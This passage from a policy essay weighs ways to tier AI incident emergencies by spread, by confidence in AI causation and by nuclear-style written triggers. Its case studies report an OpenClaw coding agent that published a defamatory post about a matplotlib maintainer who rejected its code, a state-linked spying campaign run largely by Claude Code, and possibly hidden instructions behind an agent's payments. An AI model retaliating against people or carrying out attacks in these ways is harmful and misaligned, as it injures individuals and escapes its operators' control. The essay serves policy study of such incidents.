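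The indicators for people, reposts and views rise tenfold with each level, while those for economic loss rise fourfold or fivefold. A large enough leak can reach the top level before anyone has misused the data, which suits the short reporting deadlines. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025) explains that most operators have four hours to report after learning of an incident, and one hour if it involves critical infrastructure. Few operators could establish the economic loss that quickly, but many could count the affected accounts.

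### Models that are always above the threshold

The main objection to ranking by spread is that the most popular AI models would meet any such threshold every day. OpenAI's figures for 2025 imply that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. A flaw that affected one user in 8,000 would reach 100,000 people, which is DORA's absolute threshold. A product of that size probably always has such a flaw. DORA's other threshold, 10% of users, would not be met until a flaw had affected 80 million people.

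Counting only the people a fault has actually harmed does not help much, because some harms are continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for what it called disempowerment potential, such as the risk of distorting a user's view of reality. It found severe forms in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild forms in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. These figures do not measure how much harm the chatbots caused, since some of the 560,000 would have been ill anyway and Anthropic measured only the potential for harm. But if chatbots had caused or worsened just a fifth of OpenAI's cases, more than 100,000 people would be affected.

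Mass-produced deepfakes raise a similar problem. In January 2026 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexualised images of people without their consent, and users spread them on the social network X. At its peak, Grok generated about 6,700 of these images an hour. The research group AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations.

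When Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation framework on both cases, neither reached the second-highest level of the MIT severity scale in any single category of harm. The framework still escalated both. They mostly attribute this to cross-border spread, although in one passage they cite the combined severity of the deepfakes. This supports ranking by spread, which flagged two serious problems that the severity scale rated too low. But a chatbot available worldwide will meet the spread criterion every month. Officials would then have to keep the alert in force permanently, which would make it meaningless, or learn to ignore it and miss any deterioration.

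The paper proposes using an abnormal change as the trigger. Banks lose money to fraud every day, and their regulators watch for losses that exceed an agreed tolerance rather than treating each day's losses as an emergency. For continuing harms from AI, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) likewise calls for acceptable baselines and a decision on what rate or size of change should trigger escalation.

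With 560,000 affected users a week, a trigger based on statistical significance alone would be far too sensitive. If each case were independent, chance would typically move the weekly total by only about 750 people, so a rise of 0.4% would look significant. School holidays or a change in how OpenAI classifies conversations could easily have a larger effect. The tolerance has to reflect how much additional harm would justify a response. A 10% rise, for example, would mean 56,000 more people a week.

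Slow deterioration is harder to catch. An alarm set at 10% weekly growth in the number of affected users would miss growth of 2% a week, even though the number would almost triple in a year. Anthropic found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, the kind of change that a week-by-week comparison can miss. Also comparing each week with a fixed date would solve this, as long as the rate on that date was acceptable.

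Developers currently choose their own baselines, and their measures are not comparable. OpenAI counts users with signs of illness, while Anthropic counts conversations with a potential for harm. Both have published one-off studies, but a baseline trigger requires continuous monitoring with agreed definitions. For some harms, no baseline is tolerable. A steady output of sexual images of children would not set off a trigger based only on change, so the police and regulators would have to act on it regardless of the emergency tier.

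## The case for ranking by confidence that an AI was the cause

The case for ranking emergencies by confidence that an AI was the cause is that measures aimed at an AI only work if the AI is involved, so stronger measures should need stronger evidence. An official can know how bad an emergency is and how far it could reach without knowing whether switching off an AI system would help. If someone with a stolen password is causing the trouble by hand, a shutdown leaves the intruder free to carry on and takes a useful system away from everyone else.

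### Three claims in "an AI did it"

"An AI did it" can mean up to three things. The table lists each meaning with the evidence for or against it and the responses that depend on it.

| Claim | Useful evidence | Responses that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution: an AI system carried out the actions | Speed and timing of the actions, style of any text, records of calls to a model | Pausing the agent, limiting its permissions, blocking automated accounts |
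| Autonomy: no person directed it to do so | Prompts, the operator's messages, configuration files | Retraining or recalling the model if nobody gave the order, pursuing a culprit if somebody did |
| Identity: a particular model, run by a particular party, was responsible | The provider's account records, payment details, network data | Suspending that account or model, questioning its operator, warning its other users |

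In the invoice case, nobody could tell from the logs whether a faulty update or a criminal's hidden instructions had caused the payments. This leaves the agent's autonomy in doubt but not its execution, because the agent made the payments either way and pausing it would stop them. An official therefore doesn't need to know whether the AI was "at fault" before pausing it. She will need to know later, to decide whether the vendor should repair the update or the police should look for a thief.

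Autonomy is also a matter of degree. A person can dictate every step, set a goal and let the AI choose the method, or write a combative personality into its configuration file and leave it running unsupervised.

Outsiders can rarely check whether an AI caused an incident, because developers hold the best evidence and, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Under the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories would give authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis, as far as they could reconstruct them.

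### How much evidence a measure needs

The earlier rule for false alarms also works here, with *p* as the probability that the AI is the cause rather than the probability that the emergency is real. If *B* is the net benefit of acting against the AI when it is the cause, and *C* the cost of acting against it when it is not, acting is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose an electricity company discovers that either its own AI maintenance agent or an intruder with a stolen password has been making harmful changes to its control software at night. A cheap measure is to have an engineer approve every change the agent makes. That costs $10,000 in overtime if the agent is not the cause and brings a net benefit of $990,000 if it is, so it is worth doing once *p*, the probability that the agent is the cause, passes 1%. A more expensive measure is to shut the agent down at every site.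 That costs $6 million in delayed repairs if the agent is not the cause and brings a net benefit of $2 million if it is, counting only the damage that the engineers' approvals would miss. A shutdown is therefore worth doing once *p* passes 75%.

A wrong shutdown can cost more than the lost service. The engineers may think they have dealt with the problem and stop looking for the intruder. If the intruder then does another $12 million of damage, *C* rises to $18 million and the threshold rises to 90%.

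Now suppose that in four out of five similar cases elsewhere the cause turned out to be an intruder, so the company starts with *p* at 20%. This is enough for the approvals and far short of a shutdown. An engineer then notices that the changes arrived at regular intervals, matching the agent's own schedule. She thinks there was a 90% chance of seeing this pattern if the agent is the cause and a 10% chance if an intruder is. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

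(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

One clue has more than tripled the probability, which is still just below the shutdown threshold. The result depends heavily on the 10% estimate. An intruder could have scheduled the changes with a simple script, and if the engineer puts the chance of an intruder producing this pattern at 60% instead of 10%, the new probability is only 27%.

Stronger measures need stronger evidence only when the stakes are the same, because higher stakes lower the threshold, as they do for false alarms. If the harmful changes could cause a blackout and the same $6 million shutdown would bring a net benefit of $594 million, the threshold for shutting down falls to 1%.

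### How existing schemes grade causation

The EU AI Act already requires different levels of evidence for different harms. In the European Commission's published text of Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The first report may be incomplete. Accepting weaker evidence for a death makes sense because an early report takes little effort and may prevent another death.

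To protect evidence, the same article bars a provider from altering the AI system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it has first informed the authorities. In an emergency, this rule can conflict with the wish to install a fix immediately.

The type of causal link required is a separate question from how sure the provider must be that the link exists. According to DLA Piper's summary, the Commission's draft guidance treats a cause as direct if the harm would not have occurred without the AI system. An indirect cause works through a further step, for example when a system misreads a medical image and the doctor who relies on it chooses a harmful treatment. The draft leaves out harm from incorrect or unexpected use, which could exclude some criminal uses of AI. California's SB 53 requires that a model "materially contribute" to a catastrophe,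 which Gomez and colleagues consider a stricter test than the European one.

The AI Incident Database also uses a "but for" test, but its editors can rarely know what would have happened without the AI, so they record how sure they are. They can give causal claims one of three labels: known or observed, potential or likely, and unclear or disputed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, treats some uncertainty in incident reports as unavoidable and describes ways to work with it. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, found that outsiders nearly always know what a system was for and can often learn which technology it used, but need expert judgement to infer why it failed. Even headlines on the database's front page are hedged, including one stating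 that an AI medical scribe "reportedly" added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record.

Medicine has a more developed scale, because doctors often have to decide whether a drug or the patient's illness caused a symptom. The WHO-UMC system has six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, one for cases that can't be classified yet, and one for cases that can't be classified at all. A case is "certain" only if the timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain the symptom, and the patient responds plausibly when the doctor withdraws the drug. If necessary, the symptom must also return when the patient takes the drug again. A "probable" case requires a reasonable response to withdrawal but doesn't require a second exposure. *Clinical assessment*, a guide from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), adds that identifying a safety signal typically takes more than one report.

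Withdrawal is a useful test for AI too. The electricity company could pause its agent for one night, which would cost much less than a long shutdown. Suppose the harmful changes stop, and the engineer thinks this is three times as likely if the agent is the cause as if an intruder is. The probability that the agent is the cause then rises from 69% to 87%, enough to justify the shutdown. The company can also repeat the exposure more safely than a doctor can, by running a copy of the agent on the same inputs in an isolated environment. Even if the copy behaves well there, the original could still be the cause, since an agent may respond differently to the same input on another run.

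Gomez and colleagues first screen incidents for causation. An assessor decides whether AI was in the causal chain and records high, medium or low confidence in that judgment. If the assessor finds an AI link, the incident goes forward at any level of confidence. If the assessor finds no link, the incident drops out when confidence is high or medium, but stays in provisionally when confidence is low, while investigators look for more evidence.

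| Scheme | Strongest grade | Middle grade | Weakest grade that still counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Established link | Reasonable likelihood | Suspicion, for deaths only |
| AI Incident Database | Known or observed | Potential or likely | Unclear or disputed |
| WHO-UMC | Certain | Probable | Possible |
| Gomez and colleagues' gate | High | Medium | Low |

None of these grades is a number, so one official may mean 55% by "likely" and another 90%, which fall on either side of the electricity company's 75% threshold. The schemes for AI also give a single grade for causation, so they have no standard way to record that the AI certainly carried out the act but that its autonomy is in dispute.

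Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian police disrupted in November 2025. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that he had used AI, so the framework discarded the case at the gate. But the AI's role was unknown rather than absent, so the low-confidence rule should arguably have kept the case open, and Gomez and colleagues ask whether the gate needs a "hold for investigation" status. If investigators had confirmed that an AI helped to make the ricin, the framework would have escalated the case immediately. The same plot could rank at the bottom or the top of the scale, depending on a chat history that only the police and an AI company could check.

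### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group with links to the Chinese state using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. According to Gomez and colleagues, the group had built a framework that let the tool scout networks, find vulnerabilities, write attack code and extract data largely by itself, with people stepping in only at key decision points.

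Confidence in execution was high, and Anthropic could identify both the model and the group. For the purpose of assigning blame, the campaign was not autonomous, because people had set it up and approved the important steps. Gomez and colleagues say their confidence grades worked well for the AI's involvement but less well for its degree of autonomy, which was disputed. Their framework escalated the case because of its severity. The case did not trigger the rule for loss of control, because Anthropic could still intervene and disrupted the campaign.

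The case qualifies the claim that acting against an AI is useless when the attacker is human. That claim holds for a person working by hand, but a group that relies on an AI for most of its work loses a great deal when the provider cuts it off, at least until it finds another model. Confidence in execution and identity was enough to justify cutting the group off. Withdrawing Claude from all its users would have been disproportionate, because a particular group had directed the model to spy.

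Anthropic developed the model, detected the campaign, investigated it and published the findings. Outside researchers could not independently verify the core claims, so even a "high" grade can depend on one company's account. Anthropic had an incentive to appear vigilant, but also a reason not to publicize that spies had used its product.

### Moltbook and the disputed authors

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, posts on it announced a religion, claimed consciousness and declared humanity obsolete. An official might reasonably have raised the alarm if thousands of agents had come up with this by themselves and begun to coordinate. But *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that calls the bots' posts "more puppetry than autonomy" and reports that people posing as bots wrote many of the viral comments.

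Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much people were steering the agents on Moltbook. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes each agent on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Prompts from a person make those intervals less regular. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. An agent that posts every five hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.2.

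Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The other 29.9% were ambiguous. None of the six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent.

A security breach provided a check on the method when it took the site offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular patterns, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports the method, although it may show only that attentive owners came back first. Two other possible signs of human influence, the content of the posts and the characteristics of the owners' accounts, had no significant association with timing. Li concludes that they capture different kinds of influence, but they also don't corroborate the classification.

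Timing is better evidence about groups than about a single post. A person can write a manifesto and schedule it to appear every four hours, and an agent can post irregularly because its server keeps crashing. The exposed site also let people post as any agent, which weakens any inference about who was behind an account. Li's analysis appeared on 12 February, two weeks after the launch, which is soon enough to correct an alarm but too late to guide the decision to raise it.

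The clearest danger at Moltbook was its unprotected database, which had little to do with who wrote the manifestos. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to use financial accounts. Moltbook secured it within hours. Gomez and colleagues had only low to medium confidence that this was an AI incident, because it was close to an ordinary security failure, but it still triggered an alert under their framework. Ranking by confidence that an AI was the cause would have put the event near the bottom of the scale.

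### The coding agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from MJ Rathbun, an account belonging to an OpenClaw agent. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) noted that week. An anonymous operator later came forward and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

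The operator denied ordering or reviewing the attack, and described routinely sending the agent very short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's configuration file contained an instruction not to back down and a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an AI or prompted a chatbot by hand. Confidence that an AI carried out the attack is therefore about 95%, not counting the possibility of a hand-prompted chatbot, but confidence that it acted autonomously is only 75%.

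It is much less certain which model wrote the post. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no company could see everything the agent did. If there were four models, each equally likely to have written the post, the probability that a given model wrote it without direction would be 75% divided by four, or about 19%. A provider could reasonably search its records on that basis, but recalling a model would be hard to justify.

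The same evidence can be strong support for one claim and weak support for another. The agent was active for 59 hours without a break and published the post eight hours in, which Shambaugh took as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. This pattern is strong evidence that a person wasn't typing everything by hand. But it does little to show whether the operator ordered the agent to retaliate, since an agent following a single order could have been active for just as long. The operator's denial doesn't help much either, because an operator who gave the order would probably have denied it too.

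Shambaugh also argued that whether a person gave the order makes little difference to the public. If someone did, harassment has become easy and hard to trace, and if nobody did, agents may attack people who get in their way. He is right that both possibilities are alarming, but they call for different remedies. Tracing operators would deter deliberate harassment but do less to prevent harassment that an agent's owner never intended.

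### Health rules that apply whatever the cause

Ranking by attribution confidence conflicts with well-established practice in other fields. Gomez and colleagues note that the International Health Regulations require countries to notify the World Health Organization of a qualifying outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also covers attacks and accidents alike. DLA Piper points out that NIS2 and the EU's rules on critical infrastructure depend on whether an essential service has failed, whatever the technological cause. On this view, the cause should shape the response but not the level of alarm, because people without power need help just as urgently whether an AI or a human intruder caused the blackout.

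There is also a practical argument for this. Investigators can rarely establish intent in the first hours, and if no tier can be assigned until they do, everyone involved has a reason to keep the cause unclear. A vendor could delay an alarm by withholding its logs, or an attacker by imitating a software fault.

Supporters of this ranking can reply that health officials can ignore intent because many of their measures work regardless of it. Isolating patients slows both natural and deliberate outbreaks. But shutting down an AI agent doesn't stop an intruder who never used it. The cause also affects how much harm to expect. A stolen password may endanger one electricity company, but a fault in an AI maintenance agent endangers every company that runs it. And without a causal test, an AI emergency scale would have to cover every power cut and computer crime.

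Part of the disagreement comes from treating causation as a single question. The health rules set aside whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, which resembles the question of whether an AI acted autonomously. But national officials still assess what is spreading, specifically whether an event is "caused by or associated with" a listed disease or a new pathogen, although they need not confirm this before notifying. The closest equivalent for AI is a low bar for execution. Gomez and colleagues' framework comes close to this. It requires some AI involvement, excludes intent, and considers autonomy only where the developer may have lost control of the system.

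The objection is therefore right that officials should not have to prove autonomy or identity before they raise the alarm, but the reply is right that expensive measures aimed at a particular system need stronger evidence. The electricity company could declare an emergency while the probability that its agent is responsible is still 20%. Its engineers would start reviewing the agent's changes before approving them that night and keep looking for an intruder, but they would leave the agent running until the probability passed 75%.

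## The case for triggers written in advance, as at nuclear plants

Operators at a US nuclear plant can declare an emergency without knowing what caused it. They compare their instrument readings with a list of emergency action levels (EALs) that engineers wrote years earlier. Each EAL is an observable condition that places the plant in one of four emergency classes. Many EALs are pre-harm triggers, which are met before the accident has hurt anyone.

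Writing triggers in advance lets people settle the hardest questions before an emergency. At a nuclear plant, specialists still have to estimate how likely a falling water level is to end in a radioactive release, but they have months to debate it, and the operator on duty only has to read a gauge. This avoids much of the difficulty of ranking emergencies by expected harm.

### Three Mile Island and the standard scheme

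*Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness* (Lochbaum, 2016), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, traces EALs back to at least November 1975, before the accident that made a standard set compulsory. In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a report advising planners to prepare for a range of accidents instead of a single one. According to an NRC timeline, the report also introduced two planning zones around each plant, one reaching 10 miles for exposure to a radioactive plume and one 50 miles for contaminated food and water.

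At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began losing cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. Managers did not declare a site emergency until shortly before 7, when the fuel was already badly damaged. They declared a general emergency about half an hour later. Two days later, NRC officials recommended an evacuation because they mistook a radiation reading from directly above a plant vent for one from outside the site. There was no general evacuation, but the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave.

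The plant had raised the alarm late, and officials elsewhere had misunderstood what a reading meant. A standard scheme addresses both problems. The NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) dates the agency's first guidance on emergency action levels (EALs) to 1979, and a fuller set of criteria, written with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, to November 1980. Every plant's emergency plan must now include a standard classification scheme, with EALs based on conditions and instruments inside the plant and on radiation monitoring on and off the site.

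The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, writes the detailed guidance, and the NRC decides whether to endorse it. In March 2013, the NRC endorsed Revision 6, NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012). The latest endorsed version is Revision 7, which NEI published in September 2024 and the NRC endorsed a year later. Plants don't have to adopt it if they can meet the regulations another way. The surrounding rules may also change, since the NRC has proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

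### The four emergency classes

The table gives the four classes as Revision 6 defines them. The doses are for a person at or beyond the site boundary.

| Class | Condition of the plant | Dose that triggers it | What the declaration sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be deteriorating, or there is a security threat | None | Staff get ready and notify the authorities |
| Alert | Actual or potential substantial loss of safety | 10 millirem | Emergency staff stand by, check radiation if necessary and keep the authorities informed |
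| Site Area Emergency | Actual or likely major failure of functions that protect the public | 100 millirem | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and the people who would run a nearby evacuation take up their posts |
| General Emergency | Actual or imminent serious core damage, with possible loss of containment | 1,000 millirem | Authorities begin planned measures to protect the public |

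The highest dose, 1,000 millirem, is roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years. It is also the low end of the range at which the Environmental Protection Agency advises protecting the public early in an accident. The Alert threshold is 1% of that dose and the Site Area Emergency threshold is 10%, so both can apply well before an evacuation would make sense.

Radiation dose is only one of the criteria for assigning an emergency class. An attack on the plant, for example, is an Alert if it happens on the owner's land and a Site Area Emergency if it happens inside the more closely guarded protected area.

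Unlike an INES rating, the emergency class determines what people do next. According to the Florida Division of Emergency Management's *Nuclear Power Plants Emergency Classification Levels*, the public does not need to do anything at the two lower classes. At a Site Area Emergency, sirens sound within 10 miles to tell residents to turn on the radio or television, and non-essential workers leave the plant.

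### From a reading to a declaration

Each class has initiating conditions, which describe in general terms what has gone wrong. One condition for a Site Area Emergency is the loss of all alternating-current power while the reactor is hot. The EAL is the exact test for that condition, in this case a loss lasting 15 minutes or longer. Other EALs refer to instrument readings, laboratory results, or events such as an earthquake or the failure of an automatic shutdown.

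A blackout alone releases no radiation. It ranks so high because several plants' risk assessments had identified a long loss of power as a major contributor to the chance of core damage. The list already accounts for that probability, so the operator doesn't have to estimate it again.

Operators must also check the plant's operating mode, because the same fault can be much less urgent in a cold reactor. In March 1990 a truck hit a power line support at the Vogtle plant in Georgia while one reactor was shut down for refuelling. The reactor lost all its alternating-current power for 36 minutes, and staff declared a Site Area Emergency. Under Revision 6 the same loss would be an Alert, since operators usually have more time when the reactor is cold.

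Once the control room has indications that the plant has reached an EAL, staff have 15 minutes to assess them, choose a class and declare it. They then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. Several rules prevent these limits from becoming an excuse for delay or a cause of hasty mistakes:

- Staff must verify a reading, for example against a second instrument, but quickly enough to declare on time.
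- If an EAL requires a condition to last 15 minutes, the person in charge, called the emergency director, declares as soon as it seems likely to last that long.
- If an EAL depends on an analysis, the 15 minutes start when the results arrive.
- If a plant meets several EALs at once, the highest class applies. Two Alerts do not add up to a Site Area Emergency.

Planned maintenance that produces an expected reading does not count as an emergency if the work goes as planned and the plant stays within its licence.

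### The barrier table

A barrier is one of several independent protections whose loss brings a system closer to harming people outside it. A reactor's three barriers are the fuel cladding (the metal tubing around the fuel pellets), the reactor coolant system (the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water) and the containment (the structure around both). The table lists some of Revision 6's thresholds for a pressurised water reactor, the more common of the two main US designs.

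| Barrier | Potential loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cladding | Temperature at the core exit above about 700°F (370°C) | Temperature at the core exit above about 1,200°F (650°C), or enough radioactivity in the coolant to indicate damage to 2–5% of the cladding |
| Coolant system | A leak that operators cannot isolate and that requires a standby pump to maintain the water level | A leak that operators cannot isolate and that requires the emergency cooling system |
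| Containment | An explosive gas mixture inside, or failure of the procedure for restoring core cooling to work within 15 minutes | An open path to the environment that operators cannot close when containment should be sealed |

Staff then combine the results using three rules:

- **Alert:** loss or potential loss of either the cladding or the coolant system
- **Site Area Emergency:** loss or potential loss of any two barriers
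- **General Emergency:** loss of two barriers, and loss or potential loss of the third

Since each barrier can be intact, potentially lost or lost, there are 27 combinations. Four of them give a General Emergency, sixteen a Site Area Emergency and four an Alert. The other three, in which all the barriers are intact or only the containment is lost or potentially lost, do not reach an Alert under this table. NEI gives the containment less weight than the other two barriers, which makes sense because a damaged containment building would release little while the fuel and coolant system are intact.

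An invented accident shows how the classes follow one another:

| Time | What happens | Cladding | Coolant system | Containment | Class reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A pipe inside the containment leaks, and operators need a standby pump to maintain the water level | Intact | Potentially lost | Intact | Alert |
| 02:30 | The leak grows and the emergency cooling system has to start | Intact | Lost | Intact | Alert |
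| 03:30 | The emergency pumps have failed and the core exit passes 700°F | Potentially lost | Lost | Intact | Site Area Emergency |
| 04:00 | The core exit passes 1,200°F and operators begin the procedure to restore cooling | Lost | Lost | Intact | Site Area Emergency |
| 04:15 | The procedure has not worked | Lost | Lost | Potentially lost | General Emergency |

At 04:15 the containment is still holding the radioactive material, apart from the slight leakage its design allows. Staff have until 04:30 to declare a General Emergency and then until 04:45 to notify the state. If it is clear by 04:05 that the procedure will fail, the director should declare the emergency at once. If the containment failed at 08:00, nearby residents would have had more than three hours' warning, whereas a trigger based on a dangerous dose outside the plant would have given them no warning.

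In the containment column, a high enough radiation reading inside the building counts as a potential loss of the containment, even if nothing is wrong with the structure. NEI sets the threshold at the reading expected if 20% of the cladding had failed, which is roughly the amount of damage needed for a major release. Such a reading means that the other two barriers have already been lost, so it leads to a General Emergency. NEI does not want plants to rely on the containment at that point, because nobody can predict with confidence how it will hold up after severe core damage.

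The dose thresholds are a backup for releases that the barrier table can miss, such as one from spent fuel in a storage pool.

### When no listed condition fits

No list covers every accident, so Revision 6 also lets the emergency director declare an emergency on judgement if she decides that the actual or possible consequences reasonably meet the definition of a class. For example, if flooding disabled equipment in a combination that no engineer had foreseen, she could declare a Site Area Emergency because functions that protect the public were likely to fail. She can also judge a barrier lost or potentially lost for reasons the table does not list, and she should consider treating it as potentially lost if staff cannot monitor it.

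If the director judges that the plant will reach an EAL within a relatively short time, she should declare the emergency as if it already had. NEI considers this most important at the higher emergency classes, where the authorities need time to protect the public.

The director can use her judgement to declare an emergency when no listed condition applies. But once the plant has met an EAL, she must declare the corresponding class even if she thinks the situation looks harmless, and she can reject a reading only if it is invalid. This rule makes it harder for a manager to talk her out of an embarrassing declaration, though it also leads to some needless ones.

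### Downgrading and retraction

A plant may move to a lower emergency class when the condition that triggered the higher one has ended and the plant has met any requirements of its own. Revision 6 recommends ending an Unusual Event. Staff can downgrade or end an Alert, or a Site Area Emergency that has caused no long-term damage. After a General Emergency, or a Site Area Emergency with long-term damage, they should end the emergency and begin recovery without passing through the lower classes.

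NEI removed this table from Revision 7 after users said it was not useful. Revision 6 sets no deadline for stepping down comparable to the 15-minute limit for declaring an emergency. This difference is sensible because an unnecessary extra hour at a high class usually does less harm than losing an hour of warning.

Some conditions end before staff can declare an emergency. If pumps fail to start automatically and an operator starts them by hand before the declaration, the plant does not have to declare an emergency for the brief loss of cooling. NEI warns that the 15 minutes allowed for a declaration are not a "grace period" for fixing the problem to avoid one. An earthquake or a failed automatic shutdown still requires a declaration after it is over, because the event itself is the trigger. If staff discover that they missed an emergency that has since ended, they report it to the NRC within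 an hour of the discovery instead of declaring it.

A plant can retract an emergency declaration if it later learns that the facts did not support it. In February 2020, staff at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee declared an Unusual Event for a fire after seeing smoke. They later found an overheated transformer, with no flame and no significant heat, and retracted the notification. That October, the Monticello plant in Minnesota declared an Unusual Event when a helicopter hovered over the site for about ten minutes. Staff ended the emergency nearly six hours later, after learning that the crew was inspecting power lines for another company, and the plant later retracted the notification.

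Both cases come from Operations Support Services' *2020 U.S. Nuclear Power Industry Emergency Classification Notifications* (2021). Retracting a declaration corrects the record without treating the original decision as misconduct, which should make the next director less reluctant to declare an emergency.

### How well the scheme has worked

According to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, the United States has had no General Emergency, the top class, since the NRC set the criteria after Three Mile Island. No US power reactor has melted down in that time either, so plants have neither declared a General Emergency needlessly nor failed to declare one when they should have. They also haven't had to use the class in a real accident.

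Site Area Emergencies have been rare. Besides Vogtle, Three Mile Island declared one in February 1993, when a man drove through a gate and crashed into the turbine building. Guards found him about four hours later, unarmed.

The lower classes are more common. Operations Support Services, a consultancy, uses a benchmark of about 33 declarations a year across all classes. One earthquake, in August 2011, led to 16 Unusual Events and an Alert in a single day. In 2020 there were nine Unusual Events and nothing higher, making it the second year without an Alert. Two of the nine were at non-power reactors. Of the seven at power plants, two were the retracted cases at Watts Bar and Monticello. Another two probably would not have counted under Revision 6, which those plants had not adopted. One was for a hurricane warning, and the other was for an earthquake that people felt but the plant's instruments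 did not register.

So at least two of the seven declarations, and arguably four, were unnecessary. That would be a poor record for evacuation orders, but declaring an Unusual Event mostly puts staff on alert and informs the authorities. As the earlier arithmetic on false alarms showed, a response that causes little disruption can be worthwhile even when a real emergency is unlikely.

The consultancy credits Revision 6 for the decline in declarations, but a member of its staff helped write that revision. Fewer declarations are an improvement only if the ones no longer made would have been unnecessary.

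Staff often declare an emergency in time, but sometimes only just. At the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, a smoke alarm sounded at 12:38 on 1 May 2020, and staff declared an Unusual Event at 12:53. That August, staff at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina took about ten minutes to declare an emergency after the plant lost outside power.

Drills provide evidence of how plant staff would respond to an accident. Since 2000 the NRC has scored plants on how often their staff, mostly in drills, classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective actions accurately and on time. A score below 90% brings extra scrutiny. But the score combines all three tasks, so it can hide a weakness in one. If the three came up equally often, staff could misclassify 30% of emergencies and still score 90%, as long as they made no mistakes in the other two tasks.

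Lochbaum compiled a list of problems that NRC inspectors found between 2004 and 2014. At the Perry plant in Ohio, workers took two hours and 40 minutes over a radiation assessment that should have taken 15 minutes. In a drill at Surry in Virginia, the manager declared a simulated Site Area Emergency that the emergency action levels (EALs) did not support.

Errors in the list itself are more worrying. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin, two emergency action levels specified radiation levels above the maximum that the instruments could display, so operators could not have seen when radiation reached them. Inspectors sanctioned the owner in 2008, then found the same mistake at Prairie Island in Minnesota in 2010 and at Crystal River in Florida in 2011, where it affected a trigger for a General Emergency. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, a calculation error set the threshold for a General Emergency too low,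 which could have led to needless protective measures for the public.

Lochbaum chose these cases to show what goes wrong, so they do not give an error rate. They do show that written triggers have a weakness human judgement lacks. A bad threshold can stay in a procedure for years until an inspection or an accident exposes it, and an operator who trusts the list may assume conditions are safe because no trigger has been met.

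### What Revision 7 changed

NEI (2024) explains each change in Revision 7, several of which make emergency declarations less common. A radioactive release at twice the permitted limits for an hour is no longer an Unusual Event, because the plant can deal with it without activating its emergency plan. NEI also deleted triggers for a minor loss of water and for the loss of all but one power source in a cold reactor. It moved radiation levels that block access to necessary equipment from Alert down to Unusual Event, partly because an Alert would call out the whole emergency organisation.

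NEI based these changes on the low risk of the events and the response they would set off. The writers of a tiered scale should consider both. But the industry pays for the responses and writes the guidance, so independent review by the NRC is important.

Another deletion corrected a mistake that had stood for more than a decade. Under Revision 6, a plant could declare an Alert based on radioactivity in a liquid sample. The trigger looked precise, but staff would probably have had to collect the sample outdoors and take it to a laboratory for analysis. That could take several hours, and the assessment had to be done within 15 minutes. NEI blames insufficient vetting when it wrote Revision 6.

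The guidance still needs adjustment. In *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question* (June 2026), Young asked on NEI's behalf how boiling water reactors should apply one of Revision 7's conditions for a Site Area Emergency.

### What the scheme relies on

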